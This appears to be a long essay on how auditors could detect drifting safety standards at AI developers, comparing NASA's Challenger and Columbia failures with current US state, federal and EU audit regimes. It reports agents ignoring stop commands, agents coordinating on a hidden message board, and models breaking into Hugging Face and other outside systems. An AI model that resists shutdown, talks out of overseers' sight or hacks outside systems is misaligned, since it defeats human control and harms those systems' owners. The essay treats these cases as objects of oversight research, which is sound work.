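The invented developer's agents were supposed to ignore a stop command no more than once in 100 runs, but the fifth release ignored it 2.8 times in 100. In interviews, a tester might say that any rate above 1 in 100 should have stopped that release. The tester's manager might say that only a result much worse than the previous model's would have stopped it, and an executive might say that the team would have raised any serious problem. All three could be telling the truth, but their answers would show that nobody with the power to stop the release was applying the original limit.

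An auditor can check the answer to the question about delays. According to an Anthropic spokesperson in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. An auditor could ask the engineers on that model what caused the delay, how long it lasted and who ordered it. If they remember it the same way, this would be good evidence that the company is willing to delay training for safety.

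Gehman thought it unfair to keep criticizing NASA over O-rings and foam in hindsight, and wanted to find three other odd results that the agency had decided to live with. Staff can often name such things faster than an auditor can find them in a database, especially if the auditor asks what is routine rather than what is wrong.

The auditor should choose the people to interview, using the full staff list and the names on the records. Newcomers can describe what surprised them in their first months, before they got used to it. Former employees can speak without worrying about performance reviews, although some will have grievances. Contractors who test models may have seen results that the company's staff have not. Staff who wrote closure notes for anomalies can reread them and say whether they would close the case for the same reasons today.

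Interviewing only randomly chosen employees would miss many problems. If 1 employee in 10 knows about a problem, 30 random interviews have a 96 percent chance of including at least one person who knows. If only 10 people in a company of 5,000 know, the chance is about 6 percent. An auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 would have had a much better chance of hearing about the agents' message board by finding and interviewing the people who had looked into each alert.

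### When everyone sincerely thinks it is safe

People who have normalized a deviation will honestly tell an interviewer that nothing is wrong. Even the engineers who later opposed Challenger's launch had been approving the boosters for flight. If an auditor had asked people at each level in 1984 whether the booster joints were safe to fly, almost everyone would have said yes.

Asking people why they thought the shuttle could fly would have revealed more than asking whether it could. Leon Ray and John Miller at Marshall still disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened, and so disputed whether the second O-ring would work as a backup. Marshall and Thiokol arranged for independent tests to settle this, but the tests were unfinished when Challenger launched. So people who agreed that the shuttle could fly disagreed about what would happen if the first O-ring failed. An auditor could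 have discovered this disagreement without persuading anyone that the joint was dangerous.

People also show what they regard as normal when they rank their problems. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. An auditor who heard this in 1985 and knew that a joint failure would kill the crew would have had good reason to look further.

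Interviews can also stop an auditor from reading too much into a document. Feynman thought the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts showed recklessness, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable. Similarly, "catastrophe" was a formal category that covered more than 700 parts, and people who were really worried talked about having "a bad day". Vaughan reads "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo the same way, which is less convincing because Boisjoly also spelled out that people would die. An auditor at an AI developer should still ask what staff mean by labels such as "critical" or "expected behaviour", and when they last used one for something that worried them.

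These methods fail if everyone gives the same wrong reason. The auditor then needs an outsider with different experience, such as George Morefield, who could compare the shuttle's joints with the Titan's. Without one, the auditor has to compare results with the original limits.

Companies often use safety-culture surveys, which ask staff to rate statements such as "I can raise safety concerns freely". Surveys are cheap and can be anonymous, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen compared a survey of workers on the Snorre A oil platform, taken before a serious gas blowout in 2004, with the investigations after it. The survey results were much more favourable than the investigators' findings. A 2010 review by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found, across many studies, that past injuries predicted staff ratings of their organization's safety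 better than those ratings predicted later injuries. Good ratings may therefore mostly reflect a lack of recent accidents, which also reassured NASA.

Averages can also hide the views of the few people who know most. If 980 employees rate safety at 4.5 out of 5, and the 20 who test the most dangerous capabilities rate it at 1, the company's average is still 4.43. An auditor should break the results down by team, as far as anonymity allows, and use the breakdown to decide whom to interview.

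### What AI staff have already told outsiders

According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in November 2026 that many employees no longer thought the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

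This resembles the gap that Feynman found, but Mills's sources described only one side of it, and nobody had asked both sides the same question. Executives have also expressed alarm in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the size of the risk than about what to do about it.

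Mills's sources were people willing to talk to a reporter, and it is unclear how many others would have disagreed with them. Some of the sources did not work at the companies, but Novara Media's *Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) described them all as employees two days later. Retelling can easily make interview evidence sound stronger than it is, so an auditor should record who said what and how they knew it.

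Public departures are biased evidence in another way. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of one another, warning of risks. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that the stakes were well understood there but that the company was locked in a race. People who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, so their departure leaves a less worried workforce. If 20 people in a team of 100 are worried and 10 of them leave, the worried share falls from 20 to 11 percent, even though the company is no safer.

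People need some confidence that they will keep their jobs before they sign an open letter or organize colleagues. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes the leaders of the protests inside AI companies as elite researchers. These are the employees companies least want to lose, so their willingness to speak is weak evidence of how safe a junior tester or a contractor would feel.

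Press reports and open letters come from people who are alarmed by the risks. Colleagues affected by normalization of deviance would be calm about the same risks, so they would have no reason to call a reporter or resign. An auditor can interview them anyway, which is the main advantage of an audit over these accounts.

### Fear, contracts and rehearsed answers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter to complain that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns.

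Staff also have reason to fear for their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers after the company also fired safety researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the firings as evidence against self-regulation, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is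 arguing for a cause. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, colleagues cannot be sure of that, so some will say less to an auditor.

Whistleblower laws would not help many of them. Ordinary laws protect people who report violations of the law, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risks that worried the letter's signers were not yet illegal. Normalization of deviance is especially hard to report under such laws, because an engineer who notices that a limit has slipped over five releases may not know of any rule that was broken. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by protecting some reports of catastrophic risk, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The bill's new protections cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical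 safety incidents, which probably excludes contractors and most product engineers.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem because the company has agreed to the audit. Before the interviews start, the company should release current and former staff in writing from any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that would stop them from talking to the auditor. It should also promise not to ask who said what. If it refuses to do either, the auditor should say so in the published findings.

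The auditor probably can't protect interviewees as well as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did, because a court could order a private firm to hand over its notes, and California is already suing OpenAI. The auditor should explain this to each person at the start of the interview. Removing names is not enough in a team of three, where everyone can guess who spoke. Gehman's rule about corroboration helps here. If a tester says that staff changed a limit after a bad result, and the auditor finds the change in the version history, the published finding can cite that history instead of the tester.

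How an interviewer explains the purpose of a question also affects the answers. When Feynman was investigating odd temperature readings from the launch pad, the instrument's manufacturer stopped talking, apparently afraid of being blamed for the disaster. Feynman explained that the launch staff had not followed the instrument's manual, and that he only wanted to know how this would affect the readings. The manufacturer then told him, which let him correct the readings.

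Companies will also prepare their staff for interviews, as Marshall did for Feynman, and this is not necessarily dishonest. But people can rehearse a description of company policy more easily than an account of a particular day. An auditor who has read the file can ask who first noticed a problem, what they thought it was at the time, and whom they told. If a tester, a manager and an executive all answer in the same words, the auditor should ask each of them for an example.

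## Would the audits now planned for AI developers find it?

As of early December 2026, none of the main laws and commitments on AI safety requires anyone independent to check whether a developer's standards have loosened. To find out, an auditor would need access to the developer's old files and its testers. An Illinois law comes closest to giving auditors that access, but they will not start work under it until 2028.

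### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls AI "super intelligence." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

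Outside auditors have the narrow task of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose it sets an alarm to sound whenever two test agents communicate, then raises the threshold because it finds that the alarm sounds too often. The alarm would still be operating as intended, as NASA's readiness reviews were before Challenger.

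The commitment also allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so a company could probably meet it by hiring a firm to test its models, without anyone opening a release file. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap exists regardless. The four commitments also give auditors no right to see particular records or interview staff, so each auditor will have to negotiate access.

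In early December, the companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Nobody set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

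The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have standards, which could be useful. An auditor already at work in January could keep a dated copy of the first standards and compare every later result with it. Nobody at NASA was doing this for the O-rings. But the auditor's contract would have to allow this and last long enough for the comparison to be useful.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an auditor who checked only whether the monitoring software worked would have missed the more important problem, which was how executives responded to the warnings. To find it, the auditor would have needed to see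 who received the warnings and what they replied.

### State and European law

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, do not require independent audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives anyone looking for drift a dated public record of reasons. But no outsider has to check whether the reasons are true, and the rule does not apply when staff start interpreting an unchanged framework more loosely.

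Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied". Both describe a compliance audit. Developers must also update their frameworks every year, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company could therefore weaken a threshold in its framework in March, follow the weaker version, and pass its audit in December.

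An Illinois auditor still has some room to do more. The auditor's report must include recommendations as well as a verdict on compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developer must also hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini. A developer might dispute whether three years of old thresholds are reasonably necessary. The auditor's best reply is probably that the procedure for changing a threshold is itself an internal control, and nobody can judge it without seeing the changes. The access rule covers materials, so it is less certain that auditors can interview staff, but the law also requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which treat questioning staff as normal work.

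The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. As Gomez and colleagues explain, companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assurance that their management of systemic risk is adequate, and must report the results to the board. Checking that risk management is adequate is a better test than checking that staff followed the framework, because they can fully follow a framework that has been loosened. Signatories also have to record how and why they change their frameworks. But the company may assign the assurance to its own staff, and although the code often calls for outside evaluators, they test models rather than decisions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to help, so it could compare successive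 frameworks itself.

| Arrangement | Independent audit | Question for the auditor | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Do controls operate as intended? | Left to each contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Did the developer comply with the act? | Materials reasonably necessary, unredacted |
| California SB 53 | Not required | None | None |
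| New York RAISE Act | Not required | None | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not required for governance | Is risk management adequate? (The company may answer this itself) | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

### How much an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for independent audits, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

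| Level | Duration | Access to the organization | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organization chart, written statements, a few key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
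| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same for several separate audit teams, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when it came out.

The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, while at AAL-4 the auditor tries to rule out deliberate deception by a well-funded opponent. An auditor looking for drift has a somewhat different problem, because the staff believe what they are saying. Most of what AAL-4 adds, such as checks for tampered hardware, would not help much in finding drift.

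AAL-1 is too shallow, since a sincere statement that the company follows its framework would satisfy the auditor. AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that would support the document tests for drift. The auditor reads the company's decision records and interviews staff about how they really make decisions. The auditor also repeats some of the company's evaluations and can catch it choosing only favourable results. But *Frontier AI Auditing*'s sample conclusion for this level is that the company followed its release gate "for this deployment", and drift doesn't show in one deployment. The auditor would have to ask for the same records from earlier releases, back to the first written limit, which should add little to the cost if the company kept them.

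At AAL-3, auditors review decisions on training, release and safety exceptions as staff make them, and can read internal messages about safety. They could see an engineer's objection before it was dropped from the slides. By the proposal's estimate, this level would not be ready before early 2027, even with quick investment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for AAL-2 auditors to compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies, so their question would be wider than the one in the Accord. A company that had weakened its framework could then meet its own policies but fall short of best practice. The comparison with best practice would reveal this only if other developers had kept their standards. If every developer starts accepting the same failure, best practice shifts too, and the company's own original limit becomes the better baseline.

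### An audit team inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up an internal audit function, which most large listed companies already have. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work the team examines. The team ranks the company's risks, lists everything it could audit, and proposes a plan for the board to approve, then carries out the audits and reports the results.

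The audits can cover the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or governance, meaning who can approve a release, override a safeguard or escalate a concern. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and think the conclusions of these audits stay valid longest because decision rights seldom change. This may be too hopeful about drift, since the organization chart at Marshall hardly mattered to the O-ring decisions, and what people accepted changed within months under the same chart.

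An outside firm would be more independent than an in-house team but would expose more secrets. The proposal favours an internal chief who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. It sorts information into structural (policies and charts), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (interviews, incident records and test outputs) and technical (logs, code and infrastructure). Most of the drift tests need procedural and operational records, plus the run logs to recalculate failure rates. None of the tests needs the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and the asset companies guard most closely.

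An internal team can follow one anomaly through several releases and start a quick review without waiting for a contract. NASA's safety staff were also internal, but they depended on the shuttle program for funding, whereas this team would answer to the board.

The weakness is in how the team chooses what to audit. A risk-based plan starts from the company's risk profile, and people who have normalized a deviation will rate it as low risk. NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter, so a plan built on its own ratings would probably have left them out. The board could correct for this by reserving perhaps a fifth of every plan for problems the company calls minor, familiar or closed.

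The Accord's internal team resembles this proposal, but it must also ensure that the company fixes any problems. Internal auditors usually stay out of repairs to avoid auditing their own work.

### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers access to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their private reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

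OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limiting it to June 26 to July 13 and excluding OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. However, METR stated publicly that OpenAI had made no unmarked redaction important to METR's conclusions.

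OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. METR's draft reports noted questions and gaps in the data, and OpenAI twice invited the researchers back, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts. Listing in writing what is missing evidently has some effect, at least on a company under public scrutiny.

To find drift, though, the investigation should have focused on OpenAI's decisions rather than the agents' behaviour. Its timeline included June 27, when on-call staff advised that the test need not stop, and July 7, when testing resumed. But METR asked what the agents did and why, and worked mainly from their messages and transcripts. An auditor tracing OpenAI's decisions would have wanted the response team's notes, the restart approval and earlier alerts that staff had closed. METR has since called for deeper investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR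 urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. They would cover which training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Both questions matter, but the answers would not explain why the people who saw the message board in May did not tell the people who needed to know.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not grant it. The complaint about the terms is fair, but if OpenAI had not invited the investigators, outsiders would have had only the company's account.

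### Yearly audits of products that change monthly

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover three or four releases. A test result for one model would be out of date by the next audit, but an auditor needs several releases to see drift. Suppose the invented developer whose agents increasingly ignored a stop command had released a model every 110 days. An auditor who arrived a year after the first release would have found four releases, three of them over the original limit. NASA first accepted O-ring erosion 22 months before Challenger's last launch, so at least one yearly audit would have taken place in that period.

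Harm can come much faster at an AI developer. About six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the break-in. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 12 percent chance of falling in that period. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends full governance reviews once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Audit conclusions would expire when the conditions they relied on changed. The extra reviews should not depend on how staff rate an incident, so the auditor should be able to see every alert and start a review without asking permission.

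### Who pays, and who gets invited back

An audit firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* would add waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a public body to inspect the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

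Auditors who take no payment can still have reason to soften their reports. METR accepted no money from OpenAI, only about $400,000 worth of free model use for the experiments. But it acknowledges that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this awareness affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors would have admitted this much. A legal right of access would help, because an auditor who doesn't need an invitation has less to lose by being blunt.

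### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, particularly if several competitors use the same auditor. Concerns from Anthropic and others led Illinois legislators to clarify auditors' qualifications and add protections for proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Audits could use the same safeguards as companies planning a merger, which let a small team read sensitive files in a closed environment and keep its members out of related business decisions. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises and machines.

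Secrecy is a weaker objection to a drift audit than to a technical one, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from when a limit was raised and who approved it. Secrecy does more harm when the results are published. In Illinois the developer has to post only a "high-level summary" of the report, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A summary could truthfully state that the developer substantially complied and leave out that a failure limit had tripled.

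### Auditors who get used to it

Auditors can normalize deviance too. Even the team that reviewed the shuttle in 1999 used a past flight as its baseline. An auditor who approved a result one year will find it awkward to reject a slightly worse one the next. The Illinois test could drift in the same way. If auditors still accept three minor failures as substantial compliance in 2028, they may accept four in 2029.

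Financial auditing partly deals with this through rotation. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand over after five years. But a new auditor knows less about the company's history, which a drift audit depends on. The years-long engagements at AAL-3 have the opposite trade-off. It seems best to rotate the auditors but keep their records. Every incoming team would get the first written limits and the earlier audit reports, and would have to compare this year's results with the oldest ones before reading last year's conclusions. Illinois makes this a little easier, because developers that redact what they publish must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

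### Findings that nobody has to act on

A company may carry on even after an auditor finds drift. In 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group reported that NASA had not fully met three of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations, and NASA launched anyway. Under the Accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the pledge is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

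Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek the fines, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. A company that loosens its framework and then follows it may have violated nothing, so an auditor who noticed the change would report it as a recommendation, which the company could decline. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission would first have to show that the company had breached the AI Act.

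Legislators could make recommendations harder to ignore by requiring the board to answer each one in writing, with reasons, and the auditor to publish the answer beside the finding. The company could still refuse to restore an old limit, but a director would have to sign a statement that 2.8 failures in 100 is acceptable and explain why the limit used to be 1 in 100.
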